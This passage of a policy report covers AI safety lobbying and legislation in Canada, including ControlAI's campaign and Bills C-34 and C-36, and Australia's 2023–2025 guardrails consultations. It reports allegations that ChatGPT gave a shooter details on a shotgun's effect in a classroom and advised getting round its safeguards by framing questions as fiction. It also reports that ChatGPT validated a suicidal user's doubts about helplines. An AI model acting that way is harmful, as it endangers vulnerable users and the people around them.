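Miotti claims that ControlAI's work led to the hearings on superintelligence. Based on the public record, much of the credit belongs to Thériault, who told the committee that he had proposed the study. He said how struck he was by the experts' warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He called the warning the "Statement on Superintelligence", but the words he quoted come from a 2023 statement that Krueger says he initiated. Thériault also quoted at length from a June 2025 *La Presse* article about Bengio's fears.

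ControlAI could still have prompted his motion. Its Canadian campaign was probably a few weeks or months old when the committee adopted the motion in September 2025, and one meeting with the right MP would have been enough. His explanation doesn't rule out a briefing, because ControlAI's statement relies on the same kind of expert warning. Lobbied's entries begin in February 2026, too late to show whether Buteau had met him before the motion.

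Parliament was also going to discuss AI without the briefings. *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026) lists the industry committee among several House and Senate committees working on AI in March. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that a proposed standing committee on AI was attracting support across parties in December. A single committee looked attractive because MPs had so many AI studies under way.

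The witness list is better evidence of ControlAI's influence. Miotti, Buteau, Leahy and Alfour, who all have ties to ControlAI, testified in Parliament. Few Canadian MPs would have thought of inviting the chief technology officer of a British research firm without help. On 2 February, Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, remarked that the committee had heard from only one woman, and asked whether women in the field saw the dangers differently from the male witnesses. Her remark suggests that the witnesses came from a fairly narrow circle.

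ControlAI probably helped get a broad study of AI to spend several hours on superintelligence, but it has not shown that its work was necessary for the study to happen.

### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also tries to reach legislators through voters. Its Canadian website has a tool that it says lets people contact their MP in a minute or two. Supporters can also join local "Citizens Chapters" to meet others who share their concerns. ControlAI gives no Canadian usage figures for the tool or the chapters.

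Figures from other countries suggest that the tool produces many messages and a few supporters. Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages, about five each. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails and estimates that these directly won over 5 to 10 parliamentarians, which works out to at least a thousand emails for each supporter.

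Buteau's meetings look like a much better use of ControlAI's time than the emails. But the emails take ControlAI very little effort once the tool exists, and they may help in ways that are hard to measure. An MP who has heard from constituents may be more willing to accept a briefing, or to sign afterwards.

### Objections to the campaign

ControlAI is based in London, so it is open to the charge of foreign interference that AIGS tried to avoid by refusing American grants. Its best defence is that superintelligence would threaten every country, and that a campaign for a treaty has to operate in several of them. It also helps that Buteau worked in Montreal and that his contacts with legislators appear in lobbying records. The Bloc and MPs from both main parties have signed anyway, but the charge could become more damaging if ControlAI started to persuade people in government.

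The focus on extinction is more disputed. A legislator who thinks the idea is far-fetched may stop listening to all safety advocates, including those with more modest proposals. Geist warned the industry committee about a different danger, that pressure to "do something" about AI would produce badly designed laws. He wanted Parliament to start with privacy and transparency.

Alfour argues that policy groups have worried too much about being respectable and too little about saying what they actually fear. Legislators from several parties signed a statement that says openly that AI poses an extinction risk, which gives his view some support. But legislators who agree to a meeting may be more receptive than average, and most of those briefed had not signed by early June. Nobody knows how many of them would have supported a milder statement.

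Signing the statement doesn't commit legislators to introduce a bill, raise the issue with a minister or vote against their party. ControlAI sees it as a first step and points to Britain, where the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 one of the campaign's British supporters proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligent AI in much the same words as the Canadian statement, but would not ban it.

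Of the supporters, the three Liberals are best placed to go further because they can press ministers in their party's private meetings, though ControlAI would have trouble proving that they had done so.

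## Canada's 2026 AI bills and what advocates made of them

Mark Carney's government did not bring back AIDA. On 4 June 2026 it published a national strategy, *AI for All*, and within two weeks it introduced two narrower bills, one on social media and chatbots and the other on privacy. Both deal mainly with products and services that Canadians already use. Neither would require a company to assess the dangers of a new model while training it, a requirement safety advocates had been asking MPs for since 2023.

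### Bill C-34 and chatbots

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 got most of the attention, but the bill also regulates AI chatbots as a separate class of service. Few other countries have gone as far, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Karadeglija and Lee (2026) reported in *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* that Miller left chatbots out of the age limit because he thought they could harm children but also had a use in schools and in the AI strategy.

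The bill would cover chatbots that anyone can reach through a public website or app and that can imitate a lasting human relationship. ChatGPT and Claude probably qualify. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed points out that a talking toy may not qualify, because the child uses a device rather than a website. The same wording probably excludes models sold only to businesses and models still in the laboratory.

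A company that runs a covered chatbot would have a duty to act responsibly, which means it would have to:

- reduce the risk of the chatbot producing harmful content, in seven categories that include incitement to violence, terrorist material and content that induces children to harm themselves
- interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment
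- reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human or a doctor, encouraging violence, or manipulating users into an attachment that cuts them off from other people

The company would also have to add any protections for children that the regulations require, and publish a "digital safety plan" with its risk assessment and evidence of how well its precautions work. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026) adds that companies must be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, such as when a user intends to harm someone, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to warn the police.

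Cabinet could add other harmful behaviours by regulation. In 2024, AIGS wanted AIDA's list of high-impact uses to include dangerous capabilities such as deception, and this power might achieve something similar. A future cabinet could perhaps add helping with a cyberattack. But a court might reject an addition that had little to do with the harmful behaviours already in the bill, and the rule would still apply only to public chatbots.

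A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. Cabinet would appoint its three to five full-time members, who could audit companies, order them to change their practices and give accredited researchers access to their data. The commission would be outside the industry department, as rights groups had wanted for AIDA's regulator.

The commission would take about 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Cabinet would also have to write most of the detailed rules and choose when each part of the law takes effect, so DLA Piper expects the whole process to take years.

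The bill has moved quickly. It passed second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, less than five months after its introduction. AIDA took ten months to reach that stage, but the Liberals didn't have a majority then. In late November the House heritage committee was still hearing witnesses and had not voted on amendments.

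### The privacy bill and its regulator

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June. It is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the main federal law on how companies use personal data, and it keeps the privacy half of Bill C-27 but leaves out AIDA. The Government of Canada (2026) says the bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set a higher standard for children's data, and let people ask companies to delete information about them in some circumstances. Companies would also have to assess privacy risks before sending personal data abroad.

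The bill's main provisions on AI concern automated decisions. For example, a bank that used software to screen job applicants would have to be more open about it. AIDA would have gone further and required companies to test such a system for bias and reduce the harm it might cause.

C-36 would also rename C-34's proposed Digital Safety Commission as the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers directly to Parliament. The regulator also appears in news reports as the Canadian Digital Safety Commission.

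In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist (2026) calls this a serious loss of independence because cabinet would choose the commission's members. He found no comparable democracy where the body that polices online harm also regulates privacy in the private sector. The EU, Britain and Australia all separate the two jobs. EU law also requires an independent data protection authority, so Canada might have trouble keeping the EU's recognition of its privacy law. That recognition makes it easier for companies to move data across the Atlantic.

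The change is awkward for Philippe Dufresne, the current Privacy Commissioner, because C-36 would give someone else the powers he wanted for his office. In October he launched a code on children's privacy and told Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, that his office needed more enforcement powers.

The privacy bill has made less progress than the other bill. It was still at second reading on 16 November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026). Parliament Audit doesn't expect it to take effect until about 2030 (*Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026).

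### Fines in the billions

At a conference in Montreal in September 2026, Solomon promised a regulator that could punish abusive technology companies "with billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit quoted him and reported the limit as $10 million or 3% of global revenue. The two are consistent because both bills set the maximum at whichever amount is greater. Three per cent exceeds $10 million for a company with annual global revenue above about $333 million, and exceeds $1 billion when revenue is above about $33 billion.

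| Company's global revenue | Maximum penalty from the regulator | Maximum fine for the worst offences under C-34 | Maximum fine for the worst offences under C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $200 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Solomon was therefore right about the largest companies, and C-34 also counts the revenue of a chatbot maker's parent and sister companies. Each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. But these amounts are maximums. Under C-34, the regulator would have to consider a company's ability to pay, and penalties would be meant to make companies comply rather than to punish them. A company could also avoid liability by showing it had taken reasonable care. The fines in the last two columns would require a prosecution.

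C-34 includes no prison terms, and its maximum penalty for an individual is $50,000. AIDA would have allowed prison for its most serious offences. A few months after the federal government introduced C-34, British Columbia asked it to make AI companies criminally accountable.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. DLA Piper thinks C-34's rule on interrupting conversations is "almost certainly a direct response" to the shooting. The timing fits, because the government reconvened its expert group on online safety in March to advise on new issues.

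There were other reasons to regulate chatbots besides the shooting. Child advocates and some of the government's own advisers had also called for a bill that covered them. Kristie Carrier, a mother from New Brunswick, sued OpenAI in California in June over the death of her daughter Alice, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for more than a year. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first told Alice to seek help but later agreed with her that helplines could "feel downright dangerous". No court has tested the claim.

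The debate intensified in September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* reported on what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the chatbot had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had allegedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

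Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, then asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability". In June she had called for a strong national safety standard. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to any other company, and pointed to C-34.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the code didn't need changing. He argued that C-34 would help prosecutors by giving AI companies new legal duties. For example, a company that failed to meet one of these duties could be criminally negligent if the failure showed reckless disregard for other people's lives. At present, a prosecutor would first have to establish that a chatbot company had any duty to intervene.

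That makes C-34 more useful to a prosecutor than its lack of prison terms suggests. But the bill might not have prevented what *Mother Jones* described. The company has to interrupt when a user expresses an intention to kill, and someone who says she is writing a story hasn't expressed one. The broader duty to reduce the risk of encouraging violence might apply, depending on how strict the regulations are. Sharma's proposal has a similar problem, because a prosecutor would have to show what the company knew or should have known about one user's conversation with a machine.

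Carney told reporters on 29 September that Parliament would deal with the issue in the current session. He didn't make clear whether he meant C-34 or a new law.

### What the critics wanted

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS told The Canadian Press in June that C-34 was "an important first step" if the government wrote the bill and its regulations well. He thought rules like these would probably have saved many lives, possibly including Alice Carrier's. He wanted chatbots to recognise distress, point the user to help and end the conversation, and the bill already contains much of that. His response was modest compared with his request to MPs three months earlier for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents. But that request concerned a different subject, and AIGS, as a small group, had little to gain from attacking a bill it agreed with.

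Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, worried more about flattery. Chatbots tend to agree with their users because people like it, but this agreement can be dangerous for someone with delusions. The bill deals with manipulation that leads to social withdrawal, but a chatbot could confirm a delusion without encouraging withdrawal or violence. Cabinet would probably have to cover such cases by regulation.

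Rights groups had opposed AIDA because they thought its protections were too weak, but their main complaint about C-34 is that it could restrict people too much. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that platforms might remove controversial but lawful posts to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Conservative MPs made a similar argument at the heritage committee. Miller replied that the bill adequately protects free expression but that he was open to "reasonable" amendments.

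OpenMedia was friendlier to C-34, calling it the first serious federal effort on online safety. Its director, Matt Hatfield, testified on 17 November and asked for three changes, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. He wanted MPs from all parties to vet the commissioners, and companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression. He also wanted to drop the age limits, because studies had found that 70 to 85 per cent of under-16s in Australia were still on social media despite a similar ban. Most of these changes concern social media more than AI, but a more independent commission would also regulate chatbots better.

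CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, proposed that Canada base its AI rules on people's rights, but C-34 is mostly a list of duties owed to a regulator. The bill's text requires chatbot companies to let users flag harmful content. But according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would take users' complaints about the two kinds of content that social media services must remove, and the removal requirement doesn't apply to chatbots.

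Barry Sookman, the lawyer who had criticised the AIDA amendments in 2023, warned against regulating AI early. Early rules can lock in mistakes, but C-34 would leave most of the details to regulations, which cabinet can change. The bill would also make the minister review the whole law within three years of its start and every five years after that. Waiting would further delay the duties, which are probably years away even if MPs pass the bill soon.

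### No duties for frontier developers

The government has mostly responded to the risks of frontier AI with money and diplomacy. It has funded the Canadian AI Safety Institute and LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. Their research may show that a model is dangerous, but neither organization can order a company to fix it or keep it off the market.

Carney has also raised the idea of a technology stability board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Governments created that body after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that spread between countries and to agree on standards, but it can't force its members to adopt them. If a technology board worked the same way, Canada would still need its own law to apply the standards to AI companies. The joint statement at the United Nations in September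 2026 can't replace such a law either, because a statement between governments doesn't bind developers. These steps also fall far short of the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI's supporters in Parliament had endorsed by June.

Suppose a company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Neither bill would require the company to test for that ability during training, report it to anyone or protect the model from theft, although C-36 would cover any personal data the company used. If the company put the model into a public chatbot, it would have to deal with suicidal users and stop the chatbot from posing as a doctor, but it would have no specific duty to find out whether the chatbot could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The amended AIDA would at least have required the company to assess foreseeable harm before releasing a general-purpose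 system and to have an outsider check its work.

The government doesn't appear to have a plan to fill this gap. In its summary of the strategy, the Government of Canada (2026) says the strategy makes safety "paramount" and mentions modern privacy and online safety laws, stronger national capabilities in AI safety and better security for government systems, but it doesn't mention duties for frontier developers. In its data centre framework, published in September, the government only asks companies to follow guidelines. Carney's remark about the current session leaves room for another bill, but he was answering a question about a chatbot and a school shooting, so it would be a stretch to read it as a promise on frontier AI.

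Advocates can't easily add the missing duties to C-34 either. The bill has passed second reading, so the committee chair would probably rule that testing models in a laboratory is outside its scope. Advocates would have a better chance of persuading cabinet to use its power to list more chatbot behaviours, or a minister to introduce a separate bill.

### A House committee on AI

MPs have also divided the subject among several committees. C-34 went to the heritage committee, whose members had heard much less about advanced AI than members of the ethics and industry committees.

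Legree reported that by 1 December 2026, MPs from several parties were interested in a standing committee on AI. It would be permanent, unlike the special committee Gabriel Ste-Marie had suggested in March. Advocates would have one group of MPs to brief, and those MPs would have time to learn the subject. But industry could also lobby them more easily, and the Liberals would presumably hold most of the seats, as they do on other committees. The House hadn't created the committee by that date, and the government could still send the next AI bill elsewhere.

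## Australia's consultations on mandatory guardrails, 2023 to 2025

While Canadian MPs were examining AIDA, the Australian government was still asking the public whether the country needed an AI law. Ed Husic, the industry minister, opened one consultation in June 2023 and another in September 2024, when he proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The proposal addressed several dangers that safety advocates had raised, including some that AIDA did not cover. It never became a bill, and Husic's successor dropped it in December 2025.

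### A minister who disliked the warnings

The first consultation began on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper on whether Australia had the right arrangements for governing AI. The paper suggested a risk-based approach, with heavier duties where the possible harm was worse. It described high-risk AI as having "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" effects, and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. It left security issues out of scope, a limitation for anyone worried about AI-designed weapons or cyberattacks. The government had just announced $101.2 million for responsible AI in its budget, according to iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*.

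Good Ancestors wanted the government to hear from people worried about AI risks more serious than a faulty surgical robot. It ran workshops in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere to explain the consultation and share evidence and policy ideas. About 50 people had attended by mid-July. Roughly three-quarters of them thought they would probably send a submission, and about 70% said they probably wouldn't have done so without the workshop.

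The workshops led to nearly 40 submissions if every attendee who promised one followed through, though nobody seems to have checked. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions in total, just over a fifth of them from individuals. A few evenings of organising may therefore have produced a third of the submissions from individuals.

In July, Good Ancestors also launched Australians for AI Safety with an open letter to Husic from Australian AI experts and others. They asked him to:

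- recognise that AI could pose catastrophic and existential risks
- deal with uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones
- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety

The campaign also called for an AI commission or a similar body, according to Yanni Kyriacos, a Sydney organiser who signed the letter. Kyriacos also drafted a message that volunteers could adapt for their own politicians.

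These were modest requests. The Australian letter didn't mention bans or licences, whereas four months later AIGS asked Canadian MPs for something close to a ban on the most dangerous systems. Husic could have accepted the second request without believing that a catastrophe was likely, because governments already prepare for pandemics and other unlikely disasters.

He didn't seem interested. Mulheron (2023) reported in a radio item that month that he had called such warnings "darkly negative". Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors replied in the Australians for AI Safety press release that the signatories weren't alarmist and only wanted safety to be "part of the mix". Sadler complained that the United Nations had recognised the potential for catastrophe while the Australian government had not. The campaigners relied heavily on a warning from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, which also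 appears in Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research*.

In November 2023, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit in Britain, along with the EU and 27 other countries. Some supporters of the letter had feared that Australia would be sceptical in international talks, but it was not, at least in public. The letter may have helped, though Australia would have needed a good reason to refuse when so many allies were signing.

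### What the interim response took up

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, reported that almost everyone who made a submission wanted the government to act on the harms of AI, and most thought voluntary commitments from companies weren't enough. Industry groups preferred to amend or clarify existing acts, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI act. Nearly two years later, the government chose the approach industry groups had preferred.

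At this stage, the government concluded that existing laws probably didn't prevent AI harms before they happened, and it promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings. It also accepted that it needed to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. In the meantime, it would set up an expert group, develop a voluntary safety standard and work with industry on labels for AI-generated material.

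The safety advocates got part of what they wanted. The government mentioned catastrophic harm and "potentially dangerous frontier models", but only when summarising submissions. It promised to work with other countries on testing advanced models. Its list of immediate actions included no money for safety research, and the expert group fell well short of an AI commission.

Some people warned in their submissions that ranking AI by risk works badly for frontier models, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. For that reason, the department gave general-purpose models their own category in its next paper.

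The Australian Academy of Science called the government's interim response a sensible first step (*Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step*). The government chose to consult again before drafting any legislation, and it took nearly eight months to publish a proposal.

### The ten guardrails

Husic released the proposal on 5 September 2024. Australians wanted to know that they had protection "if things go off the rails", he said, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) sets out ten duties for developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. In plain terms, they would have had to:

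1. publish who was responsible for compliance and how they would achieve it
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. protect the system from attack and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people could oversee it and step in
6. tell people when they were dealing with AI or when AI had influenced a decision about them, and do their best to make AI-generated content detectable
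7. give people a way to challenge a decision or complain
8. share information about risks with the other companies involved
9. keep records that outsiders could check
10. complete a conformity assessment, showing that the system met the other requirements, before putting it on the market

The proposed guardrails would have applied, for example, to an employment agency that used an American company's AI system to reject job applicants. The developer would have had to test the system for discrimination and tell the agency what data went into it and where it was likely to fail. The agency would have had to assess the risks to applicants, tell them that AI was involved, and put someone in charge of complaints. If the agency found that the system was rejecting women unfairly, it would have had to inform the developer. A major change to the system would have required a new conformity assessment.

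The department proposed dividing duties according to who could address each risk, so developers would remain responsible for problems that a customer couldn't see or fix. In Canada, by contrast, Cohere had wanted to shift more of the duty to assess risks onto the businesses using a model.

These general duties included two requirements for frontier AI. The fourth guardrail would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities by trying to elicit harmful behaviour. The ninth would have required anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might develop such abilities to disclose the training run to the government.

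That second requirement went further than the amended AIDA, under which duties began only when a company put a model on the market or into use. Australian officials would have known about a dangerous model while it was still being developed. They might not have been able to do much about it, because companies would have had to disclose the model but not get permission to develop it, and the required testing only had to happen before release. The department also acknowledged that most highly capable models come from abroad. It hadn't yet settled how to enforce any of the guardrails, so it's unclear what would have happened if a foreign company had not told the government about a training run.

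The conformity assessment had a similar weakness, because the department was willing to consider letting developers assess themselves, at least while Australia had few independent experts who could do the assessments. Self-assessment would be much less reassuring for a model that might help someone make a weapon than for a payroll program, where it may be adequate.

### What counted as high-risk

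A system could become high-risk because of its use. The department proposed that organisations consider the possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- their physical or mental health and safety
- their legal position, or something about as important
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

They would then consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. A program that rejected job applicants would be high-risk, while one that filled in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably wouldn't. Facial recognition could fall on either side, depending on whether it was used to unlock your own phone or to decide who gets a government service.

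Unlike AIDA, the Australian principles covered harm to groups and society from the start. They were vaguer than a list of uses, and a company would have had to decide whether its product was risky enough for the guardrails to apply. The department asked whether people would prefer a list, as in Canada and the EU.

The other category was general-purpose models, which the department defined much as Canada had. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them because their risks are unforeseeable, and by the time a particular danger was obvious, it might be too late to prevent it.

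The proposals paper only tentatively proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, since it also asked whether all of them should be covered and how to identify the high-risk ones. One possible threshold was the use of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The glossary wrongly defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, not the total used in training.

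### How far the advocates had moved the government

The department took catastrophic risk far more seriously in the proposals paper than Husic had in 2023. It gave "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as one reason for preventing AI harms instead of waiting for lawsuits. It also discussed AI agents that might escape human control, though it said the likelihood and severity of this remained unclear because researchers had done little work on it. Good Ancestors called the paper a "substantial increase in maturity".

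The advocates can claim some credit, since someone in the department had evidently read work by people close to the campaign. An early footnote in the paper cites a University of Queensland survey on AI risk by Alexander Saeri, who had been a contact for the 2023 workshops, and two colleagues. The department used the survey to show that the public expects governments to keep AI safe.

But the department relied much more on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which came out of the Bletchley summit. It also had advice from the temporary expert group, whose members agreed that AI needed a specific regulatory response. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* lists the institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, as a member. The report and the experts probably influenced the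 wording more than an open letter from the previous year did.

The department also drew on the work of rights groups. It repeatedly cited the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2023 submission, including on bias and the unequal harm that AI can do to particular groups, and also cited Women with Disabilities Australia. Most of the paper's examples of actual harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, are the kind that rights groups had been raising for years.

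### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options, which differed mainly in whether they would reach the companies that build AI.

| Option | What would change | Who would enforce it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adapt existing laws | Each field's laws would adopt the guardrails separately | Existing regulators | Slow, inconsistent, with gaps between fields |
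| 2. Framework act | One act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, but they would bind only once other laws referred to them | Existing regulators | Limited to powers those regulators already have |
| 3. AI act | One act would impose the duties directly | A new AI regulator or an existing one with more powers, alongside other regulators | Possible duplication, plus the time and money needed for a regulator |

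Australia's medicines regulator can already require companies to test medical devices, including software, before selling them, so under option 1 it could have added the guardrails fairly easily. But many of Australia's other laws apply to businesses that use AI, and are enforced after someone has been hurt. Those laws would have limited the first two options, which might have left nobody with power over a general-purpose model before its release.

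Safety advocates had more reason to care about the choice of option than about most of the ten guardrails, because only Option 3 was sure to cover developers across the economy. It was also the option businesses had most reason to dislike, because it meant a new act and possibly a new regulator.

The department said that it would model option 3 on AIDA, with exemptions for fields that other laws already regulated adequately. AIDA lapsed four months later.

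### What people asked for

The consultation ran for 30 days and closed on 4 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*, and had published 275 of them by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). The first consultation had run for more than twice as long and attracted at least 500 submissions.

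The short deadline hurt the safety campaign. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* says the charity didn't have time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety, so it sent only its own submission. The 2023 workshops had depended on people having several weeks to attend and then write something.

Good Ancestors supported the general direction and wanted meaningful duties for frontier developers. It thought a duty to look for and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at the leading laboratories. Its main objection was that a single set of guardrails for every AI system, developer and deployer would regulate some too much and others too little.

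The University of Sydney's *USYD response to proposed mandatory AI standards* illustrates how the proposal could cover too much. The university had built chatbots and agents on general-purpose models and didn't consider these tools risky enough to need legislation. It wasn't sure whether the department meant to cover them or only the underlying models. The ten proposed guardrails could have been a nuisance for a university chatbot while still allowing a frontier developer to certify its own model.

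Good Ancestors also wanted Australia to be "courageous" and use its rules to influence behaviour around the world. The department was more cautious because it wanted Australian rules to work smoothly with those in Europe and Canada. Both approaches have some logic, since a company might ignore a demanding rule from a small market, but no small country will act first if each waits to copy the others. Good Ancestors didn't reject foreign models, and sent the department a detailed comparison of how the EU and Canada defined high-risk and general-purpose AI.

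Scientists were the most enthusiastic about the guardrails. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended option 3, along with a national investment strategy for training people and building high-performance computers. Its president had already called for the "urgent introduction" of the guardrails in *Artificial intelligence proposals find the middle ground*. The Academy wanted more AI research as well as more regulation, so it was hard to dismiss as hostile to the technology.

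Consumer and academic groups mostly agreed that Australia needed a new approach. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network supported a mandatory, preventative approach across the whole economy in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, agreed with the government that current laws and enforcement weren't fit for purpose. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) was also broadly positive and described the government's proposals paper as thoughtfully prepared.

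The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney focused more on what would happen when a company broke the rules. HTI (2024) called for legislation that built on existing laws and their enforcement mechanisms, but also raised the possibility of a new cause of action that would let people sue. This would help a job applicant rejected by a biased system. It would do less about the dangers that worry safety advocates most, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

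The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, wanted exceptions for a "whitelist" of uses that clearly serve the public good. For example, it wanted the government not to treat AI for cybersecurity as high-risk, arguing that defenders need it to keep up with attackers (AIIA 2024). It pointed to similar ideas in European and Colorado law.

The argument for exempting cybersecurity systems is reasonable for a program that filters suspicious emails. It's much weaker for a model that finds flaws in other people's software, because that ability helps anyone who obtains it. An exemption could therefore have excluded some of the systems safety advocates most wanted the guardrails to cover, unless the government wrote it very carefully.

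The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* also raised concerns about the paper, including its account of general-purpose AI, but made no specific recommendations. The bank, the university and Good Ancestors had quite different perspectives, but all told the department that this part of the proposal needed work. The department could still have gone ahead by keeping the frontier duties for the most capable models and asking much less of everyone else.

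### The Senate inquiry

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, set up in March 2024, was studying the same questions. In its proposal, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources used two submissions to the committee to explain why the definition of high-risk AI should cover threats to society as a whole. The Australian Electoral Commission's submission described AI-generated material in foreign elections, such as a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice that urged Americans not to vote in a primary. The Department of Home Affairs' submission described seven ways AI could affect democracy, from polarisation to deception.

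In its November 2024 report, the committee recommended a dedicated act for high-risk AI across the whole economy, in line with option 3. The act would combine general principles with a list of high-risk uses, and the list would include general-purpose models such as large language models. This legal structure was about as good as safety advocates could have hoped for, but the recommendation addressed high-risk AI in general and wasn't a plan for preventing loss of control.

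Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, so the pressure on the government came from its own party as well as the crossbench. Ministers were not obliged to follow the committee's advice, and they eventually ignored it.

### Why the government changed its mind

Husic still hadn't introduced a bill by the May 2025 election, seven months after the consultation closed. He then lost his cabinet post in a reshuffle driven by a contest between Labor's factions, and Tim Ayres replaced him. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) reports that campaigners sent Ayres an open letter on his first day and complained that Husic had been slow to act.

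They were right about the delay. A government can usually drop a proposals paper more easily than a bill it has already introduced. Husic had come to support binding rules, but he left his successor no bill to defend in Parliament. If he had moved faster, a change of minister might have mattered less.

Economic arguments were also getting stronger inside the government. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had commented on the definition of high-risk AI and the legal options in its October 2024 submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps, and argued that AI-specific rules should be a last resort.

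The Commission reasoned that many AI harms are familiar. A misleading advertisement is misleading whether or not a machine wrote it, and a second set of rules could add costs without adding protection. It therefore wanted the government to find out what existing law can't do before writing new law. That is sensible, but the department had already identified several gaps in 2024, including the lack of rules for developers during training. The reviews it had funded in its 2024 budget covered health care, consumer law and copyright, and none was an obvious place to decide what a company should do with a dangerous unreleased model.

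Both sides said they wanted Australians to use more AI. Husic's department had argued that public distrust was holding back adoption and that guardrails would help. The campaigners made much the same case to Ayres. Critics of regulation thought compliance costs would hold back adoption. The evidence for low trust was fairly good, but it doesn't show how much ten legal duties would have raised trust. People might distrust AI because it makes mistakes or threatens their jobs, and a conformity certificate wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

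Changes abroad had also made the proposal harder to defend. The department had presented it as a way to bring Australia closer to the EU and Canada, and had taken the idea of disclosing training runs from an executive order by President Biden. In January 2025, Canada's AI bill died and Donald Trump revoked the order. The EU still had its AI Act, but a minister worried about investment could now argue that Australia risked getting ahead of other countries.

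### The National AI Plan

Ayres released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, with a speech at the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney. The government would rely on "established laws" to deal with AI's risks, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. It would update those laws where necessary and set up an AI safety institute with about $30 million to monitor AI and advise on where the government needed to do more.

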